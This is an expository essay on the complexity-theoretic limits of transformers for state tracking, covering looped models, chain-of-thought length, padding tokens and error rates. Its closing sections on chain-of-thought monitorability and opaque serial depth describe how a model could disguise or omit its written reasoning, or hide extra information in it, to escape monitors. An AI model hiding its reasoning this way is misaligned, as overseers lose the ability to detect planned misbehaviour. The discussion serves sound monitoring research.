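Specifying what each loop should compute gives much better results. *PAR* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) looped the middle 8 of the 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model. It trained loop k to predict the state after the first k swaps, and rescaled the vectors after every loop to stop them from growing or shrinking. After training on lists of at most 32 swaps, the model placed all five objects correctly on an average of 95.5% of 512-swap lists.

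Both changes were necessary. In a related test on S₅, with training on at most 16 moves, the full method worked at 16 times the training length. Without the rescaling, it failed before 2.2 times that length, and with only final answers as targets, no run got beyond 8 times. Results also varied between runs on larger models. For each of three versions of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the best run was perfect at 256 moves, but the averages across runs ranged from 58% to 81%.

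This method generalises because its depth grows in proportion to n. A list of 512 swaps takes 512 loops of 8 layers, or more than 4,000 layers in sequence, whereas doubling would take nine rounds. One of Wang and colleagues' models was still 99% accurate at 512 moves when it made two moves per loop, but this only halves the number of loops.

Some looped models can track state with far fewer loops than tokens. In *Rotate the Loop*, Zemtsov, Klepach and colleagues (2026) trained models on words of length 128 with up to 32 loops, changing only how the state passes from one loop to the next. The standard design multiplies each entry of the state by its own factor between 0 and 1, while theirs rotates pairs of entries. The table shows how often each design got the final product right, given that the earlier products were right.

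| Group and design | 16 loops | 32 loops | 48 loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₅, standard | 54% | 69% | 77% |
| A₅, best with rotations | 81% | 89% | 93% |
| S₅, standard | 40% | 53% | 60% |
| S₅, best with rotations | 71% | 81% | 84% |

With 16 loops for 128 elements, a model must combine about eight elements per loop on average. The results don't show whether it doubles the span it has combined with each loop or adds about eight elements each time. The models also improved when given 48 loops, more than they had in training. Zemtsov and colleagues compare the standard design to linear recurrences without negative eigenvalues, which cannot track parity. But the theorem behind that limit doesn't apply here because the block inside the loop is non-linear, and the standard design did learn a good deal.

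Work on the internals of looped models suggests why they break down on long inputs. In *Beyond the Training Horizon*, Liang, Jin and Pan (2026) trained two designs to follow a chain of relations through a knowledge graph, with at most 11 steps in training. One design keeps the current entity at the answer token and applies the next relation in each loop. Its vectors mark which relations it has already used. Making the relation at position 14 look used reduced accuracy on that step to 9.4%, and reversing the mark restored it to 93.8%. The other design passes the current entity along from token to token.

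On longer chains, the first design's marks and stored entity became less reliable, as did the entities the second design passed along. Neither model corrected many of its mistakes, so errors accumulated. Looping may still help a model progress steadily through the steps. In *Inside the Loop* (2026), a 4-layer block run eight times moved through the steps of a similar task gradually, while in a model with 32 separate layers and the same training, the steps appeared only in the last layers.

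### Does the limit matter at real context lengths?

A strong objection to the circuit results is that no real model has to handle arbitrarily long inputs. Merrill and colleagues put the usual training contexts at 64,000 to a million tokens. Log₂ of a million is about 20, while large models have dozens of layers. In the comments on the Computational Complexity blog's post *AI and the Power of Nonuniform Circuits* (2025), which uses TC⁰ as a rough model of neural networks, a reader asked why depth should count as constant when each new model has more layers. Someone conceded in reply that asymptotic results are hard to match with real systems.

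The objection is right that the theorem predicts no failure at any length a current model can accept, but a round can take several layers. Liu and colleagues' construction needs only about one layer per round, or about 20 layers for a million updates, but it relies on special positional encodings and a simplified transformer. The table compares Merrill and Sabharwal's two constructions, which keep more of the standard design, with the formula fitted to their trained models.

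| Updates | Rounds | Separate layers | Shared block | Trained models, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 29 | 57 | 13 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 45 | 89 | 32 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 69 | 137 | 61 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 85 | 169 | 80 |

Only the first figure in the last column is within the range that Merrill and Sabharwal tested. If the formula held up to a million updates, that many would take 80 layers, the same number as Llama 3.1 70B has. By that estimate, a large model has roughly the depth that the task requires. A method that took only one or two layers per round would leave many layers free. Liu and colleagues' construction is such a method in theory, and the small models in *Ceiling of a Task* suggest that trained models can use as few layers per round at short lengths.

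A language model processing prose also has to use some of its layers to find the words that make up each update before it can combine updates. In the A₅ experiments, each permutation was a single token. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* tested the effect by writing each swap as a short sentence. With standard positional encodings, the looped model was still perfect on the training lengths, but its accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps fell from 18.0% with single tokens to 0.3% with sentences. Without positional encodings, it got 90.6% with single tokens but didn't learn the task with sentences.

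Two things make this depth requirement easier to meet. Attention heads in the same layer work in parallel, so unrelated work takes up width more than depth. Prose also contains fewer state updates than tokens. If each swap takes ten tokens, a million tokens contain 100,000 swaps, which saves three rounds.

The larger problem is that training often fails to find a solution even when the model has plenty of depth for one. *Ceiling of a Task* asked Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters to combine four elements of A₅, described in words, which needs no more than two rounds. Without written reasoning, no model scored above 3%, compared with 1.7% for guessing, and they did no better on solvable groups of the same size. These models had no special training on the task, but training doesn't always help at longer lengths. Wang and colleagues trained a 48-layer model, with separate weights for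 each layer, on sequences of at most 16 moves. It was right 39% of the time on 32 moves and did no better than guessing on 64. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 48 layers should be enough for about 10,000 updates, though they trained their models on longer sequences and with a label at every token.

Similar problems arise with graphs. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) finds that a transformer learns a general algorithm for connectivity only with the right training data. So most failures at the lengths people have tested come from learning, and adding layers alone will not fix them.

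If TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no choice of weights lets a fixed number of layers solve S₅ words of every length. More training data, polynomially greater width, or a fixed number of loops cannot change this. Depth must grow with input length, but the conjecture doesn't imply that it must grow as fast as log n. Known circuits for S₅ need only about log n/log log n levels. An 80-layer model could in principle be right on every S₅ word that fits into a million tokens. But if its context kept growing without more layers or loops, it would eventually get some words wrong.

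## How many written reasoning steps does state tracking need?

A transformer runs all its layers for every token it writes, so it can spread a long calculation over many passes by writing a chain of thought. This is text that it produces before its answer and reads back as input. For state tracking, the simplest chain of thought records the state after each update.

Suppose the input lists three swaps of five balls, and the model begins by writing the starting row, 12345.

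| Pass | Last row written | Next swap in the input | New row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12345 | positions 1 and 3 | 32145 |
| 2 | 32145 | positions 3 and 5 | 32541 |
| 3 | 32541 | positions 2 and 4 | 34521 |

Each pass combines one row with one swap. With 120 rows and 10 possible swaps, a table of 1,200 entries covers every case, and a feed-forward network can store it. A list of n swaps takes n lookups in the same table. This is the running-state method with the text as the memory.

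The model also has to find the right swap for each pass. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how to do this by counting with attention. The input begins with a start marker. At the third swap, one head spreads its attention evenly over the marker and the two earlier swaps, reading 1 from the marker and 0 from each swap, so the average is 1/3. At the written row 32541, a head does the same with the marker and the two earlier rows and also gets 1/3. The model turns each fraction x into the vector (x, 1, −x, −1) and rescales it to length 1. The dot product of two such vectors is 1 only if the fractions are equal, so another head can match the row to the third swap.

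A perfect match scores 1, but near misses score almost as high. Comparing 1/3 with 1/2 gives about 0.990, and near the 100th swap, neighbours fall short of a perfect match by only about five billionths. The proof therefore uses averaging hard attention, along with a slightly generalised form of layer normalisation. With these assumptions, a single model can solve the word problem of any finite monoid at every length, writing about one token per update.

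### Logarithmic, linear and polynomial steps

The number of written steps matters in much the same way as running time does for an ordinary computer.

| Written steps for n input tokens | Problems a fixed-depth transformer can solve | S₅ word problem |
|---|---|---|
| up to a multiple of log n | none outside TC⁰ | out of reach if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ |
| proportional to n | every finite-state task, and some harder ones | solvable |
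| any polynomial in n | exactly P | solvable |

For logarithmically many steps, Merrill and Sabharwal prove only that the model stays within L, the problems solvable with logarithmic memory. This doesn't settle the question for S₅, because L contains NC¹. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) settles it by showing that the model stays within TC⁰. If a model writes log₂ n tokens and chooses each from two symbols, it can produce only n different traces. A TC⁰ circuit can test all of them in parallel, checking whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one trace passes, and the circuit outputs that trace's answer. A larger vocabulary raises the number of traces to a higher power of n, but the circuit's size is still polynomial.

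S₅ therefore needs more than logarithmically many steps if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, but the conjecture doesn't imply that it needs n steps. Li and colleagues also prove that if a model's vectors can grow polynomially with the input length, each written step can simulate a TC⁰ circuit. Such a circuit can multiply about log n permutations with a lookup table, so on the order of n/log n steps are enough.

With linearly many steps, a transformer can do more than finite-state tasks. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can use t written steps to simulate t steps of a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. The transformer cannot revise its text, so each token records one change: the symbol written, the direction of movement and the machine's new internal state. One head adds up all the movements so far to find the machine's position on the tape. Another head finds the most recent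 token that records a write at that position, which gives the symbol now there. Finding the latest write is the flip-flop problem, which a shallow transformer can solve.

In the other direction, an ordinary computer can simulate n + t passes of a transformer in about (n + t)² time, ignoring logarithmic factors, because each token is compared with at most n + t earlier ones. Transformers with polynomially many steps can therefore solve exactly the problems in P. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that with no limit on the number of steps, transformers can simulate arbitrary Turing machines.

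Li and colleagues prove a similar result for circuits. A transformer with T written steps can evaluate any circuit with T gates, however deep, by writing the value of one gate at each step. The positional encoding of each token specifies the type of the next gate and where its inputs are, attention fetches those values, and the feed-forward network combines them. For example, a circuit might compute NOT x₁ and then AND the result with x₂. If x₁ is 0 and x₂ is 1, the trace is 1, 1. Each written value goes back in at the bottom layer, so each pass through the layers only has to compute one gate.

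A circuit that applies n permutations one after another has size proportional to n, so this construction again gives a trace of linear length for S₅. It works even when each number has a fixed number of bits, although a model with that precision cannot compute parity in a single pass. However, its vectors need about log n entries to distinguish the positions. Its positional encodings also contain the circuit, so each input length needs a different transformer, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal use one model for all lengths.

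### Training with and without a trace

Li and colleagues trained transformers on lists of S₅ permutations, each written as five digits in brackets. Some models had to give the final arrangement directly, and others wrote every partial product first. A third group was trained to predict the partial products at earlier positions but did not receive them as input.

The third group is needed as a control because a chain of thought gives a model more labels to learn from as well as more passes through its layers. Without a trace, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing among five digits, even when the models had the extra labels. With a trace, even models with few layers did well, although they were scored more strictly because a trace counted as correct only if every token was right.

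Labels alone were enough for shallow models to learn addition modulo 7, which is in TC⁰, at moderate lengths, although written steps still helped on longer lists. Liu and colleagues' transformers had also learned S₅ at length 100 from a label at every position. Li and colleagues' models without written steps may therefore have failed partly because of how they were trained, not only because they had too few layers.

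### Can the trace be shorter?

Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers*, bound the number of written steps needed by models in which each head reads exactly one position. These models need no written steps for finite-state tasks in AC⁰, but for any finite-state task outside AC⁰, including parity and S₅, the number of steps must grow in proportion to the input length. This lower bound doesn't depend on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

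The proof for parity assumes that a model computes parity with a trace much shorter than its N input bits. We can fix some of the bits so that they misdirect the attention heads and each vector depends on at most c of the remaining bits, where c does not grow with N. Each written token then also depends on only a few free bits, and we can fix those too. Because the trace is short, a large share of the input is still free once every token, including the answer, is determined. Flipping one free bit changes the parity but not the model's answer, so the model is wrong on one of the two inputs.

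This argument does not apply to averaging attention, because one head can attend to every bit at once. Transformers with averaging attention can compute parity with no written steps. For S₅, the only known lower bound for them is the conditional one, that the number of steps must grow faster than log n. Amiri and colleagues leave open whether another type of transformer could learn a much shorter trace for any of the tasks they study.

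In experiments, transformers learned parity on up to 500 bits when they wrote the running parity after every bit. They still succeeded when writing only every second or third value, but generally not with larger gaps. A trained model can evidently do a few updates between written states. Two early reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and o1-mini, also wrote reasoning traces for parity whose length grew at least linearly with input length.

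Written steps help with parity even though parity is in TC⁰, probably because they avoid its high sensitivity. Each written token depends only on the previous parity and one new bit.

### Blank tokens give room but no sequence

Extra tokens can also be blanks added to the input, rather than tokens the model generates. The blanks are fixed in advance, so the model can process them in parallel. But a blank carries no result back to the bottom layer, so the longest chain of calculation is still one pass through the layers.

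Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, prove that fixed-depth transformers with polynomially many blanks can solve exactly the problems in TC⁰. They use a known result that every TC⁰ problem can be described by a formula about positions in the input, with phrases such as "there is a position i" and "for most pairs of positions i and j". For a formula with k variables and an input of n tokens, the model gets nᵏ blanks, one for each way of assigning positions to the variables. With 100 input tokens and two variables, that is 10,000 blanks. The blank for positions 3 and 7 can check whether there is an "a" at position 3 and a "b" at position 7. A head in a later layer can then attend to all the blanks to check whether most pairs pass. Each layer evaluates one level of the formula for every assignment at once, and the formula does not get longer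 with the input, so the number of layers stays fixed.

Combining blanks with loops adds depth. TCᵈ is defined like TC⁰, except that the depth may grow like (log n)ᵈ.

| Extra computation | Exact class |
|---|---|
| polynomially many blanks | TC⁰ |
| polynomially many blanks and about log n loops | TC¹ |
| polynomially many blanks and about (log n)ᵈ loops | TCᵈ |
| polynomially many written steps | P |

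The S₅ word problem is in TC¹, so log n loops are enough, but more blank tokens at fixed depth do not help if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹. The union of all the TCᵈ classes is NC, which complexity theorists take to be the problems that benefit greatly from parallel computing. They expect P to be larger than NC. If it is, written steps can solve problems that blank tokens cannot, even with (log n)ᵈ loops for any fixed d. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, looped transformers can match a deterministic chain of thought with the same number of iterations, so the advantage comes from the number of sequential steps, not the text.

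Svete and colleagues show that at fixed bit precision, transformers with blanks and loops reach at most ACᵈ, the corresponding classes without threshold gates. AC¹ still contains the word problem of S₅, but AC⁰ does not even contain parity.

Trained models also seem to benefit little from blank tokens such as dots. In experiments by Amiri and colleagues, dots helped far less than written parities, even when there were many more dots than input bits. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Jason Wei and others in which prompting a language model to write dots did no better than asking for the answer directly. Amiri and colleagues also prove that a hard-attention model that can write only dots would need more than polynomially many of them to compute parity.

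### Learning to write the steps

Even if a short procedure exists, training may not find it, as Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge about their constructions. Researchers have now proved that training can succeed for simple models.

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that gradient descent can teach a one-layer transformer to track state by writing out reasoning steps. The result covers cyclic groups, such as counters, and symmetric groups, including those whose word problems are NC¹-complete. Training can therefore find a step-by-step solution to a task that no fixed-depth transformer can solve in a single pass if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

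For cyclic groups, but not for symmetric groups, the model learns to handle much longer traces than it saw in training. The paper attributes this to the structure of the updates. In a counter, exactly one update leads from any given state to any other. In S₅, 24 of the 120 permutations move a ball from position 1 to position 3, so seeing where one ball went does not identify the update.

These models learn from examples of complete traces. Reasoning models are often trained by reinforcement learning with a reward only for the final answer, so their training doesn't directly specify which steps to write. Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) study this with a puzzle in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*. The input lists the links of two separate chains in arbitrary order, followed by a starting point. The model must find the end of the chain that contains this point.

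The puzzle is related to S₅ because a list of permutations of five balls can be drawn as a graph, with five nodes for each stage and a link from each node to the position where the next permutation sends it. Tracking a ball then means following a path through the graph. Ran-Milo and colleagues use a reduction of this kind to prove that, if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, no fixed-depth transformer can solve the puzzle in a constant number of steps.

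With enough written steps, a one-layer transformer can solve the puzzle by following the links forward. It can also get almost full reward by moving back and forth along the right chain until it happens to reach the end. Ran-Milo and colleagues prove that training leads to the forward method, even though the reward doesn't penalise long traces.

This requires enough examples that start near the end of a chain. With enough of them, training takes polynomial time, and the model can also solve examples that start farther from the end than any it has seen. If they are too rare, the model barely changes even after exponentially long training. A likely reason is that an untrained model moves randomly between two long chains and reaches the correct end about half the time, so the reward depends little on its early steps. When an example starts one link from the end, the model can earn the reward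 with a single correct step.

The proof covers a one-layer transformer with a simplified form of attention that can write only points in the chains. Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern when they relaxed most of these assumptions, and their experiments with Qwen-based models on mathematics problems also supported it. Their results are consistent with training on S₅, where models often succeed only when sequences start short and lengthen in stages.

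### Errors over a long trace

Each written state depends on the one before it, so a long trace requires a very low error rate per step. The table gives the probability that every step is correct, assuming errors are independent.

| Errors per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90.5% | 36.8% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.0% | 90.5% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 99.0% | 90.5% |

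Whether a mistake affects the final answer depends on the updates. If a variable has the wrong value, the next overwrite corrects it. A permutation never corrects a mistake, because it always sends different arrangements to different arrangements. Once a written row of balls is wrong, it stays wrong until another mistake happens to cancel the first, which is unlikely with 119 wrong arrangements. With a light switch, any second mistake cancels the first. At one error per 1,000 steps, the chance of making no mistakes in 1,000 flips is about 37%, but the final state is right about 57% of the time, which is still only slightly better than guessing.

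The assumption of independent errors is probably too optimistic for long lists. As the list grows, the model has to pick out the next update from a larger number of similar ones, and it may never have been trained to find the 5,000th. The poor length generalisation proved for symmetric groups also suggests that later steps can be less reliable. Both effects may help explain why frontier models score lower on StateBench's longer problems.

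A model could make fewer errors by doing every step three times and taking the majority result. If the errors were independent, one error per 1,000 steps would become about three per million, and 1,000 steps would all be right about 99.7% of the time. But a model that misreads an instruction once is likely to misread it again, so the real gain would be smaller. The repetition would also triple the length of a trace that is already slow to produce.

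### Must long reasoning be readable?

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) use the depth limit to argue that people can monitor AI models' reasoning. Information in a transformer moves only from lower layers to higher ones, unless the model writes a token and reads it back, so any sufficiently long chain of serial reasoning must pass through the text. Models learn to write from human language, so by default people can read that text and look for signs of planned misbehaviour.

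The first part of the argument is sound for an ordinary transformer, but it leaves open how long is "sufficiently long". Permutations of five objects are a poor example here, because large models may already have enough layers to combine very long lists of them. One stronger example, used by Li and colleagues, is squaring a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed modulus. For suitably chosen large moduli, cryptographers assume that n squarings take nearly n steps in sequence, however many processors are available. If the assumption is right, a model that had to do far more squarings than its depth allowed would have to write down intermediate results.

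Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, measure how much sequential computation a model can do out of sight. They treat a model as a circuit of simple operations and mark the points where its contents are readable, such as written tokens. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between readable points, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Nobody can easily find the shallowest circuit, so they calculate upper bounds. For Google's Gemma 3 models, these range from 4,490 operations for the smallest model to 11,662 for the largest. Context length has little effect. The bound for the smallest model is

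4,370 + 8 log₂ T,

where T is the number of tokens, and even the maximum context adds only 120.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, use slightly different operations, each of which may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d entries and S tokens, the depth is roughly

L(4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

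with the logarithms rounded up. Most of this comes from matrix multiplication, because adding d numbers in pairs takes log₂ d rounds. With 80 layers, 8,192 entries and 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 6,880. One operation of this kind can multiply two permutations in S₅, so the tree of pairs for a million permutations has a depth of only 20. The measure therefore gives no reason to think that tracking five objects must appear in the text at any practical length.

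These figures are limits on what any weights could do, and trained models do much less. Qwen3.8-27B, for example, could rarely combine even two permutations without written steps. Current models therefore need written steps for much easier tasks than the depth limit implies. This extra need comes from their training, and better training could remove it without changing the architecture.

Architecture can also change the limit itself. Sheffield and colleagues find that no open-weight model with a readable chain of thought has a depth above 17,000, and that depth has grown slowly. Some other designs would increase it sharply:

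- Running a block of layers in a loop multiplies the block's depth by the number of loops.
- If a model passes vectors back to itself in place of words, the depth of one pass is multiplied by the number of such steps.
- A non-linear recurrent layer can add depth at every token. Linear recurrences add less, because a computer can combine their steps in pairs, but Sheffield and colleagues still find more depth per layer in Kimi-K3, which uses Gated DeltaNet.

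Some of the changes that let a model track state in a single pass therefore also let it do more reasoning that nobody can read. Sheffield and colleagues note that the chain of thought of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is much harder to monitor than those of its predecessors. They think greater depth may have contributed, but the cause is unclear. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

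The depth also depends on what counts as readable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a passage and revises it over many rounds. Its depth is about 1.1 times that of the matching Gemma 4 model if people can read the drafts, and 28.6 times if they cannot. Sheffield and colleagues count a token as readable if the model first learned it from human material such as text or code and has not been altered to treat it as another kind of data. This rule avoids judging each text and lets a developer calculate the depth before training begins. However, reinforcement learning could later make the text incomprehensible without changing the calculated depth.

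Even when a model has to write out steps, the depth argument shows only that some information must pass through the text, not how the model must express it. A model tracking five balls could write 1 for ball 2 and 2 for ball 1 throughout, then switch them back at the end and reach the right answer. The swapped rows would mislead a reader without harming the calculation. The model could also leave out two of every three rows, as Amiri and colleagues' parity models did, and work out the missing ones internally. A row of five balls carries only about 7 bits, so a few sentences have plenty of room for other information.

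Korbak and colleagues accept most of these limits. The text may contain only the harmless part of the reasoning, and some dangerous actions may need little reasoning. Models also tend to think aloud when they don't have to, which has helped researchers catch misbehaviour, but a future model could stop doing so or disguise its reasoning. Training can also weaken the link between the text and the model's reasoning, for example by rewarding chains of thought that look acceptable. Korbak and colleagues therefore recommend monitoring as one safeguard among several, and ask developers to keep measuring how well it works. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures: legibility, which is whether a reader can follow the text, and coverage, which is whether the text contains the reasoning needed for the answer.

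Korbak and colleagues also suggest changing the written reasoning to see whether the answer changes. State tracking suits this test unusually well. If someone exchanges balls 2 and 4 in one written row, a model that relies on that row should exchange them in its final answer. A checker can also compare every row with the list of swaps, whereas there is usually no such list for checking a written plan or argument.
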